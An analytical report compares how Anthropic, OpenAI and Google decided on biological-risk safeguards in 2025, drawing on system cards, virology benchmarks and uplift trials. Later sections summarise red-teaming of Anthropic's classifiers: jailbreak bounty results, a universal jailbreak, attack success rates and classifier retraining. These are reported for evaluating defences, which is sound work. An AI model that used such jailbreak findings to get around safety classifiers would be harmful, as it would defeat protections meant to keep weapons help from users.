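OpenAI gave quite different reasons in July and August. In July, it suggested that small gains might already have taken its models over the High threshold. In August, it placed a newer model, gpt-5-thinking, just short of that threshold but still labelled it High, applying the safeguards mainly as preparation. It could hardly have reused the July argument, because the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had tested gpt-5-thinking and found it broadly similar in biological capability to o3, which OpenAI had kept below High in April. By its own account, OpenAI had changed its view of when to prepare.

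Of OpenAI's statements, its August explanation best supports the idea that Anthropic influenced it. OpenAI gave much the same reason for acting early that Anthropic had given in May, which was that a company learns from running safeguards early. But OpenAI had already reported in June that it learned from running early safeguards on its own models, so it did not need Anthropic's example to reach that view. OpenAI also had reason to be consistent. It had classified ChatGPT Agent as High three weeks before releasing GPT-5, and would have had to explain leaving the label off the newer model.

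Heidecke's forecast about the successors of o3 fits GPT-5 better than it fits ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI lists gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, but it introduced the agent as a new model in o3's own family. If Heidecke meant "successors" strictly, OpenAI gave the agent its label a little ahead of the plan he had described. But he may well have been speaking loosely, and one word in an interview is weak evidence.

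### Google's reasons

Google gave a reason specific to Deep Think. Under its framework, Google tests its most powerful models regularly and also tests any model that might be an exceptional advance on earlier ones. Google said it ran the full set of tests on Deep Think because of "exceptional differences" from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had already evaluated. This matches the reported remark at Google's I/O event, two days before Anthropic's release, that Deep Think needed more safety evaluation. A reason that a company gave both before and after the supposed influence is better evidence than one it gave only afterwards.

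Google also said that it had based its assessment mainly on the model's general capabilities and a red-teaming exercise added specially for Deep Think. In that exercise, experts estimated how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model and how much time it would save. They disagreed about the attacker's chances without the model, but thought it helped substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process. Outside testers reported more mixed interim results. They found that the model's answers could be specific and sometimes actionable, but also contained errors that only an expert would notice.

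This reasoning depended on judgement at almost every point. Google acknowledged that its evaluation process was still evolving and that it had become better at identifying where a model could give significant help. Deep Think may therefore have reached the alert threshold partly because Google was examining its models more closely than before. The capability explanation assumes that the models changed while the standard of judgement did not, which by Google's own account was not entirely true. Anthropic could in principle have been one reason for the closer examination, as could the outside experts Google consulted.

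Google's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal governance body, reviewed the model's safety case before launch. Google, like OpenAI, gave reasons based on its own procedure, and Google did not say that it had considered anyone else's.

### What the silence about Anthropic is worth

Neither OpenAI nor Google refused to mention competitors. They mentioned them as rivals in performance:

- In the Deep Think card, Google compared its model with OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 on mathematics, coding and general reasoning. Anthropic appears only through Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model that Google used as a baseline in a test of machine learning research. Google did not refer to ASL-3.
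- In the ChatGPT Agent card, OpenAI credited a long list of testers and contractors, among them SecureBio, Gryphon Scientific, Signature Science and FAR.AI. It did not mention Anthropic. It did report FAR.AI's view that the agent seemed to resist biological jailbreaks better than other models the group had tested comparably, but did not say whose models those were.
- In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI printed SecureBio's biology scores for Grok 4 beside those for its own models. Claude Opus 4 is not in that table, and OpenAI did not mention Anthropic in its stated grounds for the High designation.

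Reporters connected OpenAI's June warning to Anthropic's new precautions, although the companies did not. Axios mentioned the two together, and the next day *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding* (Nolan, 2025) went further, describing ASL-3 to Fortune's readers in some detail. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Nolan's request for comment, which she had made outside working hours. The two articles don't show what OpenAI was thinking, but they do show that from June onwards, any company launching a powerful model with weaker biological safeguards than Anthropic's could expect journalists to make the comparison. That pressure can work even if nobody at the company admires Anthropic or studies its methods.

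If Anthropic's activation did influence OpenAI or Google, they probably would not have said so. Crediting a competitor's safeguards would suggest that the competitor was ahead on safety and that the company's own customers would have had less protection without it. It would also fit poorly with the companies' safety frameworks, under which each company is supposed to act on its own assessment of its own model. System cards follow the same order, with the company reporting its tests, naming the level and describing the safeguards. A team that had debated ASL-3 throughout June would still have written up its decision in that form. The cards are therefore good evidence of which tests the companies ran and which results they thought important, but much weaker evidence of what else the decision-makers considered.

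A company's silence about Anthropic is only weak evidence that Anthropic didn't influence its decision, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose we start with a 50% chance of influence, and that an influenced company would stay silent about it 90% of the time, while an uninfluenced company would always be silent. Silence should then lower the estimate to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5), or about 47%. If an influenced company would stay silent only 60% of the time, the estimate falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or about 38%. The starting estimate and the rates are invented, but silence would be strong evidence only if these companies were unusually candid about their competitors.

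OpenAI may be more candid than most companies, since its April footnotes credited Anthropic and Meta. But those acknowledgements were easy to make because they concerned only procedure. Saying that a competitor's launch had changed its view of how dangerous its own product was would have been a much larger admission. OpenAI's later silence is therefore only slightly stronger evidence than Google's that Anthropic's activation had no influence.

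Anthropic, by contrast, has an incentive to overstate its influence. It benefits if people believe that its policies raise standards across the industry, because that helps to justify a safety-minded company building powerful models. This is a reason to discount its claim to have encouraged rivals' frameworks. But Anthropic published the claim alongside an admission that another of its main hopes had failed, which a company interested only in looking good would have left out. Its account of its own uncertainty is more credible than its account of its effect on others, because it knows its own test results but can only infer other companies' motives.

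### What each company meant by precaution

All three companies described their decisions as precautionary, but the arguments behind the word differ.

Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. OpenAI instead looked for evidence that its model had crossed the capability threshold, did not find enough, and applied the safeguards anyway. It did not argue that it had failed to rule the danger out. If OpenAI had taken its reasoning from Anthropic, one would expect its explanation to include that argument, which was central to Anthropic's published case and would also have justified OpenAI's decision.

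Google's reasoning was much closer to Anthropic's. Google said it added mitigations because it "cannot rule out" that Deep Think had reached the critical capability level (CCL), and by November it had made this a regular category. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google wrote that when it cannot exclude the possibility that a model has reached a CCL, it designates the model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and mitigates accordingly. Anthropic already had such a rule in force before it released Opus 4. This rule is the strongest candidate for an idea that a competitor may have adopted from the ASL-3 decision.

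The wording itself proves little, because Google had used it before. Google's February 2025 framework includes a critical capability level for models that might evade human oversight, defined as the point at which Google "cannot rule out" the model seriously undermining human control. Google therefore had the phrase and a version of the idea three months before ASL-3, and applying them to weapons in August would have been a small change. A company also has few options when a test gives no clear answer. It can assume that the model is safe, assume that it is dangerous, or wait for a better test, and in summer 2025 waiting would have meant holding back a finished product.

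Google's reasoning resembles Anthropic's more closely than OpenAI's does, but Google's preparations are harder to date and less fully documented. It would be easier to credit Anthropic with an influence if the company with the more similar reasoning also had the fuller record.

### What happened to the designations afterwards

If the companies acted because of their own test results, later results should have affected their later decisions. The table lists the main decisions up to November 2025 and the reasons the companies gave.

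| Model | Status | Main stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3, provisionally | Anthropic could not rule out the need for it, and wanted the protections in place early |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | High, as a precaution | Small gains over models already on the cusp might add up to a crossing |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Alert threshold reached, CCL undecided | Experts saw substantial help with some parts of an attack |
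| GPT-5 (gpt-5-thinking), August 2025 | High, as a precaution | Readiness for future updates to a model still on the cusp |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Below the alert threshold | Answers lacked the novelty and detail to help low- to medium-resourced attackers significantly |

Of the three companies, only Google reported in this period whether its model had actually reached the threshold. In November, it announced that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think had not reached the CCL. The precaution was reasonable given what Google knew in August, but in hindsight, by Google's own standard, the model had not needed the treatment its framework reserves for models at the CCL.

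Gemini 3 Pro was rated lower still and did not trigger the alert, although it scored higher than Deep Think on some multiple-choice tests of laboratory biology. The third version of Google's framework, issued in September, had meanwhile redefined the level as enough help to low- and medium-resourced actors to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" in a set of reference scenarios. Google said this was better calibrated to real-world harm than its earlier approach, which had focused mainly on what a model could do in isolation. Google's experts found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved people time in collecting public information. External testers thought it could save time for technically trained users but was of minimal use, and sometimes a hindrance, to people with less training.

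The change is defensible, since a model can score well on a virology quiz without being able to help someone make a working weapon. But it also makes the results for Gemini 3 Pro and Deep Think hard to compare. Gemini 3 Pro may have fallen below the alert threshold because it was less worrying than Deep Think had seemed, because Google had moved the threshold, or both.

Google's decision to keep its safeguards on is more surprising. By its own measure, it no longer had a model near the threshold, and it had cleared the model that first prompted the safeguards. It described the decision as continuing a precautionary approach. The capability explanation had fitted Google's conduct well until then, but a company guided purely by its own test results would at least have considered relaxing its safeguards. Ordinary reasons could explain this, since Google already had the safeguards in place and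 could expect to need them again before long. But by November both of its main rivals were also running biological safeguards on their best models, and Google would have stood out if it had removed its own. Anthropic's example could plausibly have mattered more in discouraging Google from removing its safeguards than it had in August, though Google did not give this as a reason.

Anthropic also kept its ASL-3 safeguards and improved them over the nine months after activation. It had called the activation provisional, but the evidence never became clear enough to settle whether the safeguards were needed. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its models now passed most of the biological tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing those tests was not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to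 try to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that developers have released stronger models by the time they finish.

OpenAI's explanation for GPT-5 implied that the safeguards would be permanent. A company that applies safeguards to prepare for future updates has no obvious point at which to remove them, because there will always be another update. By that reasoning, the High designation is more like a standing policy for OpenAI's strongest models than a measurement of a particular model.

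The reasons the three companies gave in 2025 are therefore better evidence of why each company first acted than of why it continued.

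## Evidence from biological capability tests

If the capability explanation is right, scores should have risen markedly in the models that triggered the new safeguards and reached similar levels at all three companies. The published results support the first prediction fairly well for Anthropic, partly for Google and only weakly for OpenAI. They barely test the second, because the companies mostly ran different tests or different versions of the same test.

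### One virology test in several versions

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and its collaborators described in an April 2025 paper, is the closest thing to a shared measure. Its questions are about how to fix a virology experiment that has gone wrong, and many include an image. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) compared eight developers' biological tests. They explain that SecureBio wanted questions that depend on practical knowledge and that nobody could answer by searching the web. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

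Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all used some form of this test in 2025:

| Model | Version of the test | Human baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Multiple-select, with images | 22.1% | Above the experts, and slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | Single-select, 350 questions | 40% | Above the baseline, but no higher than earlier models |
| gpt-5-thinking (OpenAI) | Multiple-select | 22.1% | Above the experts |
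| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google) | Earlier version, single-select | Not given | Higher than earlier Gemini models |

A VCT score means little unless one knows which version of the test produced it. In the single-select version, a model picks one answer. In the multiple-select version, it has to pick every correct answer and no wrong ones, so guessing helps much less. This probably explains most of the gap between people's scores, which are 40% on the single-select version and 22.1% on the multiple-select version. A text-only version leaves out the 172 of 279 questions that need an image. Experts score 21.1% on it, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

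Beating human experts on this test didn't trigger any company's safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten them, and Anthropic released it under ASL-2. At OpenAI, even the much older GPT-4o scored above the human average on the 350 questions. Anthropic's models had passed the threshold it set for this test, and it wrote in the Opus 4 system card that it considered the test saturated, meaning that the test no longer helped to show that a model was safe. Ho and Berg did not count it as saturated, because models were still far from a perfect score. Later results support them on that point. *RSP Evaluations*, a third party's extract from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives scores of 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.4% for Mythos Preview.

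### Anthropic's trial with people

Anthropic has argued that developers should judge biological risk by comparing what people achieve with a model to what they achieve with only the internet, rather than relying on a quiz alone. It ran such a trial on Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

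| Group | Average score | Uplift over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70× |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53× |

In the previous round of testing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift was 1.53× under Deloitte's updated rubric. Opus 4 therefore improved on it much more than Sonnet 4 did, as the capability explanation predicts for a model that triggers new safeguards.

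But Opus 4 did not exceed Anthropic's limit. The company had decided in advance that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5× or more would add significant risk. The control group scored 25%, so the Opus 4 group would have had to score above 70% to exceed the lower limit, and it scored 63%. Anthropic concluded that this was too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

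That was sensible given how small the trial was. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had about nine people, the true uplift could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8× to 3.6×. If they are standard errors, the range is wider. A trial of this size could not show whether the model was above or below 2.8×. Ho and Berg also pointed out that 5× a control score of 25% would be 125%, so it is unclear how any model could have reached the upper limit unless scores can exceed 100%. Anthropic gave an alternative upper limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but did not explain how the two limits were related.

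Anthropic's other tests of Opus 4 were mixed:

- *Long virology tasks.* Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the dangerous capability and one above 80% as evidence for it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task, taking its best of five attempts, and 72% on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%.
- *Expert red teaming.* Over three days of testing, Deloitte's specialists found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. They also found critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.
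- *Weapons knowledge.* Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions, when Anthropic's threshold was 27. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had managed 18.
- *Evading DNA screening.* Companies that make synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. No Claude model could design fragments that would both assemble correctly and evade screening.

The gains came mostly in long tasks that resemble an attacker's work, and hardly at all in short questions. I expect the long tasks to matter more for real risk, and Anthropic gave them more weight. So the capability explanation fits Anthropic well, although Anthropic relied on its own judgement as well as test results when it put Opus 4 under ASL-3.

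### Google's results for Deep Think

Google's Deep Think also scored higher than the best earlier Gemini model on every multiple-choice test that Google reported: the virology questions, three parts of a laboratory benchmark called LAB-Bench, and the biology and chemistry parts of a test of hazardous knowledge called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Google averaged each score over 100 runs with the answers shuffled, so luck is unlikely to explain the gains.

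The meaning of the gains is less clear. Google treats the knowledge in these questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so a low score is reassuring, but a high score does not settle whether a model could help someone cause such harm. Ho and Berg are especially doubtful about LAB-Bench and WMDP. LAB-Bench covers general laboratory work, and its protocol questions require models to find errors deliberately introduced into public protocols, when a real attacker could look up the correct version. Many WMDP questions reminded them of a science quiz.

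Google also had experts grade longer written answers. Deep Think's answers were often more detailed than those earlier models gave to the same prompts, and sometimes more accurate. Some answers were precise enough that someone might be able to act on them, but the model did not consistently help with all the difficult steps.

The red-teaming exercise that helped trigger the alert is also hard to interpret, because Google did not publish the experts' estimates as numbers. Without the same exercise on Gemini 2.5 Pro, nobody can tell how much of the experts' concern was about capabilities that the older model lacked.

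Google's outside testers had found that its models could not reliably turn knowledge into complete, error-free protocols. Their mixed interim results for Deep Think suggest that the models improved steadily, with no obvious jump in biological capability in the model that triggered the safeguards.

### Which figures are comparable

Comparisons between models from one company are fairly safe when the company used the same version of a test. Comparisons between companies are much harder:

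- *Uplift trials.* Anthropic's 2.53× has no published counterpart. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), from July of that year, lists no such trial for OpenAI or Google.
- *Protocol questions.* Anthropic and Google used the multiple-choice version from LAB-Bench. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions so that models had to write their own answers, which makes them harder.
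- *Expert opinions.* All three companies asked specialists to probe their models, but with different tasks, experts and amounts of time.

Ho and Berg noticed the same problem in June 2025. They thought OpenAI's o4-mini was broadly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody knew how it would have done in Anthropic's uplift trial. They also counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 and four for o3 and o4-mini. Simple question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google's.

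A company that runs ten tests is more likely to get a worrying result than a company that runs four. Anthropic may therefore have found reason for concern earlier than its competitors would have with an identical model.

The best cross-company figures come from SecureBio, which ran its own tests on models from OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI published them with GPT-5:

| Model | VCT | VCT, text only | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | World-Class Biology |
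|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 41.4% | 46.0% | 53.7% | 48.0% | 47.6% |
| o3 | 42.0% | 44.8% | 58.3% | 49.2% | 44.1% |
| o3, helpful-only | – | 40.4% | 46.0% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | – | 45.8% | 51.4% | 51.7% | 37.4% |
| Human experts | 22.6% | – | 30.8% | 32.4% | – |

OpenAI trained a "helpful-only" version of o3 not to refuse dangerous requests. On the human pathogen test, this version scored 12 points below the ordinary o3, a bigger gap than the 7 points between o3 and Grok 4. Small differences between companies' models therefore mean very little unless the testers used equivalent versions.

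The three leading models in the table have similar scores, all well above those of human experts where SecureBio gives an expert baseline. This is consistent with different companies reaching similar biological capabilities in summer 2025. However, the table includes neither Claude Opus 4 nor Deep Think. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were plausibly all at about the same level, but the published tests don't establish this.

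### From o3 to ChatGPT Agent

Comparing OpenAI's own models provides a better check on the capability explanation. Within four months, OpenAI ran many of the same tests on one model that it left below High and two that it treated as High.

| Test | o3 (April, below High) | ChatGPT Agent (July, High) | gpt-5-thinking (August, High) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Above the 40% human average | Above 40%, no higher than earlier models | Above the 22.1% expert baseline on the harder version |
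| 108 open-ended protocol questions (median expert 42%) | 43% with browsing, which OpenAI later revised to below 42% | Best score so far, but below 42% | Below 42% and below ChatGPT Agent |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge | Above 63% (80th percentile of experts), below 80% (expert consensus) | In the same range | In the same range, below o3 |

In April, OpenAI reported that a helpful-only o3 with web access had beaten the median expert on the protocol questions, but it still judged o3 to be below High. By July, it had removed more of the web pages that might have given answers away, and o3's score had fallen below the expert median. OpenAI then gave the High designation to an agent that had not beaten the median expert either. OpenAI had not said that beating the median expert was its threshold for High, but the figures available at each launch show that the designation did not simply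 follow the score.

SecureBio compared the two models by hand, giving the agent "hard" questions, which o3 had answered correctly in at most three of ten runs, and control questions that o3 always got right. On the VCT, the agent did the same as o3, answering the 10 control questions correctly and failing the 15 hard ones. On samples of the human pathogen and molecular biology tests, it scored below o3. However, the product seemed to change during testing and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of doing long searches, so those results are not very informative.

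The agent improved most clearly on World-Class Biology, a set of very difficult questions written by experienced biologists. SecureBio picked ten questions that mainly required searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 correct answers over ten runs.

There are two reasons to be suspicious of this result. The sample is only ten questions, although an agent with o3's 15% success rate would get four or more right only about 5% of the time. The bigger concern is how SecureBio chose the questions. If you pick questions that one model gets wrong, a different model will tend to beat it on them even if the two are equally good overall. o3 scored 44.1% on the full test in SecureBio's later runs, so an equally good model with completely unrelated strengths would get about 4 of these 10 questions right on average.

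I don't think selection explains most of the gain, though. SecureBio chose the hard VCT questions in much the same way, and o3 scores 42% on that test overall. A model with strengths unrelated to o3's should therefore have answered about 6 of those 15 questions correctly, but the agent failed them. This suggests that o3 and the agent had very similar weaknesses, as one would expect from two models in the same family, and that the agent really was better at questions that required a lot of searching.

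Experts had similar impressions. SecureBio thought the agent performed at about o3's level, except that its ability to find and combine many sources gave it some "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be useful to an attacker. Two of its virologists spent about ten hours with the agent and found it better at citing obscure publications and handling several related requests at once. Seven other experts invited by OpenAI thought it could do days of research in minutes.

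But those seven experts expected graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience to benefit most. They thought an undergraduate would still need practical skills and judgement, and that the agent's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The High threshold is about novices, so it was not quite meant to cover this kind of gain.

It is also unclear how new the gain was. OpenAI's deep research tool, which OpenAI had rated Medium, had been doing long literature searches since February. SecureBio's published scores compare the agent with o3, but a comparison with deep research would have been more useful.

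### Three readings of the new label

One possible explanation for OpenAI's stronger safeguards is the one it gave, that small gains had added up. This fits ChatGPT Agent fairly well, since it was somewhat better than o3 at a skill that matters for misuse. It is a poor fit for gpt-5-thinking, which had no such gain. In addition to the scores above, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.825 on SecureBio's long task in designing viral DNA, compared with 0.830 for o3 (using helpful-only versions of both). On OpenAI's new test of laboratory troubleshooting, it scored one percentage point higher than o3.

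Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's safeguards had become ready. In April, a High designation could have delayed o3 until its protections were sufficient. By July, OpenAI had most of them in place, so the designation would cause much less delay. This would explain why the label changed when most of the scores didn't. It also wouldn't imply bad faith, since people are more willing to make the cautious call on unclear evidence when it causes little delay.

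The remaining explanation is that Anthropic's release made OpenAI less comfortable launching a similar model without stricter safeguards. If so, we would expect OpenAI to have started applying safeguards at test scores that had not previously led it to do so. It did this with gpt-5-thinking and came close to doing it with ChatGPT Agent.

But we would expect the same pattern if OpenAI had acted because its safeguards were ready, or because an outside expert had advised it to be more careful. The scores are evidence that something other than measured capability changed between April and August, but not of what it was.

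OpenAI's treatment of o3 that August provides a little evidence. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone could download and modify, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it and compared it with o3. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), describes o3 as below High in biology and notes that OpenAI had recently treated ChatGPT Agent as High. So OpenAI had not reclassified o3 after its decision on ChatGPT Agent.

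On SecureBio's tests, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded even this version did not reach High. That same month, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High, although SecureBio had also found it broadly similar to o3.

OpenAI therefore had three models at roughly the same level on SecureBio's tests, and it applied the High designation to only one of them. I think the readiness of its safeguards explains this best. OpenAI runs GPT-5 on its own servers and could add monitoring and blocking. It could not do that for a model that people run on their own computers, so calling gpt-oss High would probably have meant not releasing it. A company might reasonably demand stronger evidence before giving up a release. A cynic would say that OpenAI applied the label where it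 could still release the model.

Like OpenAI's choice to leave o3's label unchanged in June, this is modest evidence that Anthropic's example did not lead OpenAI to lower its bar for what counts as dangerous. Anthropic could still have affected how OpenAI treated the flagship products that people would compare directly with Claude.

### What happened in a laboratory

The tests so far measure answers and plans, not whether a novice with a model can do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial designed to test this, which ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. OpenAI and Google made their decisions that same summer, but the results came out in February 2026, too late to inform those decisions.

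The trial's 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. They worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with the safety classifiers turned off. These included Opus 4 and o3 from the start and GPT-5 from 7 August. Participants attempted a set of tasks that used a harmless virus and together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were, in order, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

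Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the test (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 people without access (6.6%). The difference is too small to be meaningful, and two more successes in the model group would have reversed it.

The other results were somewhat more favourable to the models:

- In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. The difference just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions.
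- The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a slight hindrance or a substantial help.

The trial was too small to settle the question, mainly because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models did not help.

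It is better evidence of a gap between benchmark scores and performance in the laboratory. These models beat expert virologists on written questions, but both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences or materials for the assembly task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Hong and colleagues also suggest that participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. For example, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did not do noticeably better in cell culture.

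The 1.4× from the laboratory isn't comparable with Anthropic's 2.53×, because Anthropic compared the quality of written plans, whereas Hong and colleagues compared people's chances of completing physical tasks. The participants also used models from all three companies, so the trial can't show whether Opus 4 was more helpful than o3, or whether OpenAI was right to put GPT-5 above the threshold and o3 below it.

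*RSP Evaluations* reports a later Anthropic uplift trial in virology, in which participants averaged 0.27 without a model and 0.68 with the most autonomous version of Claude Mythos Preview. That ratio of 2.5 is almost exactly what Anthropic found for Opus 4, even though Mythos Preview is far more capable. The tasks were probably different or harder, which is another reason not to compare uplift ratios directly across trials. However, participants' plans contained fewer critical failures with Mythos Preview than with Claude Opus 4.6, an average of 4.3 against 6.6.

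The written tests are also no easier to interpret for stronger models. SecureBio tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that they beat all the expert scores on its question-and-answer tests. Their results on longer tasks were strong but less conclusive.

### Why the tests leave the date open

Anthropic distinguishes between "rule-out" tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold, and "rule-in" tests, which can show that it is above one. Most of its tests are rule-out tests, which are relatively cheap and work well as long as models do badly on them. Rule-in tests usually need trials with people, which are slow and expensive. Hong and colleagues' trial shows that even eight weeks in a laboratory may not give a clear answer.

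As models improve, they start to fail rule-out tests long before anyone can show that they are dangerous. Ho and Berg similarly argue that a poor benchmark score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is "highly ambiguous". They concluded that the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that models could help amateurs make biological weapons, but thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3 because the tests could not rule out that possibility.

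For OpenAI, this period of ambiguous results began by February 2025 and was still going on when it released GPT-5 in August. Throughout that time, the company could have defended either acting or waiting.

A simple model shows how a competitor's example could affect a company's decision to apply safeguards. Suppose the company thinks its model would give dangerous help with probability *p*. Let *L* be the harm that safeguards would prevent in that case, and *C* the downside of the safeguards, including annoyed customers and delayed releases. The company should apply them if *pL* > *C*, or equivalently if *p* > *C*/*L*.

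Say that *p* is 20% and *C*/*L* is 25%. The company waits. Then a competitor releases a model with strict safeguards. Customers now have less reason to leave over blocked requests, since the competitor blocks them too, and journalists will ask why the company is doing less. If this reduces *C*/*L* to 15%, the company acts, even though it has learned nothing new about its own model. If its tests had put *p* at 2% or 90%, the competitor's example would have made no difference. (The numbers are made up, and real companies are not this tidy.)

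A competitor's decision could also raise *p* a little. If Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, OpenAI had some reason to worry about a model of similar ability. But OpenAI had its own test results and SecureBio's, so I expect this effect to be small.

The same calculation shows why the scores can't separate influence from readiness. *C* also falls when a company finishes building its safeguards, because it has already paid most of the cost. In both cases, the company becomes more cautious while its test results stay the same, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI between April and August.

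## Evidence from the design of the safeguards

Another way to look for influence is to compare the companies' safeguards, because a company that borrows a design often keeps details it had no particular reason to choose.

A shared feature is good evidence of copying only if independent designers would rarely choose it. If 95% of them would filter a chatbot's answers, finding a filter at OpenAI multiplies the odds that it copied Anthropic by at most about 1.05 (1/0.95). If only 10% would choose a feature, finding it could multiply those odds by up to ten. Both percentages are invented for illustration. Even a rare feature is evidence of copying only if Anthropic published it first and the other company did not already have its own version.

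### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's main protection against misuse, the Constitutional Classifiers, is a set of language models trained to block harmful prompts and answers in real time. Anthropic first writes a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into those that are prohibited, those that are clearly harmless, and those that could be legitimate but would also help with a weapon. It then generates many example prompts and answers of each kind to train the classifiers. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the constitution and generate more examples.

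*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which Anthropic posted on 3 February 2025, describes the method and gives results for two research versions. In tests of the prototype, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a single method that would get all ten forbidden questions answered, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Anthropic tested a leaner version with 10,000 machine-generated attacks, which succeeded 86% of the time against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

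Anthropic also let the public attack a guarded model for a week that February. Of the 339 people who got past the first of eight questions, four got through all eight, after about 50 hours of work on average. Anthropic counted one of their methods as a universal jailbreak.

The version deployed with Claude Opus 4 used smaller classifiers than the one the public had attacked and was designed to raise fewer false alarms. Anthropic acknowledged in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that this could make it less robust. In automated tests, however, it blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks from earlier bounty testing, compared with 93.1% for an older version. It blocked everything from Anthropic's biology uplift trial, but only 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test and 64.6% of the WMDP questions. Those lower figures are not very worrying, since both tests leave out the most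 hazardous material and the classifiers are not meant to block every question in them.

Anthropic supplements its live classifiers with slower protections. It runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for misuse that the live ones missed, and contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials. Anthropic also exempts some customers from the blocks after checking that they are legitimate organisations with a real need and decent security.

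When someone finds a new jailbreak, Anthropic can generate variations on it and retrain the classifiers. In a trial on old red-teaming data, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took an hour or two, although deployment could add days. On a set of advanced biology questions, the false alarm rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, which legitimate biologists would notice. Anthropic expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

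Under the security half of ASL-3, two people must approve any access to the model's weights, and company laptops can run only approved software. Anthropic says that many of these controls follow established practice elsewhere, but it described one as "more unique" and experimental: a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them under a low enough limit, and would risk detection. In May 2025 the limits were still preliminary.

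### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI relies first on training the model. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI sorted biological content into three categories:

- *Weaponization* is help that has hardly any legitimate use. OpenAI trained the model to refuse it.
- *High-risk dual use* is practical help with designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating agent, even for a vaccine. The model should not give detailed, usable instructions.
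- *Low-risk dual use* is general scientific explanation that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

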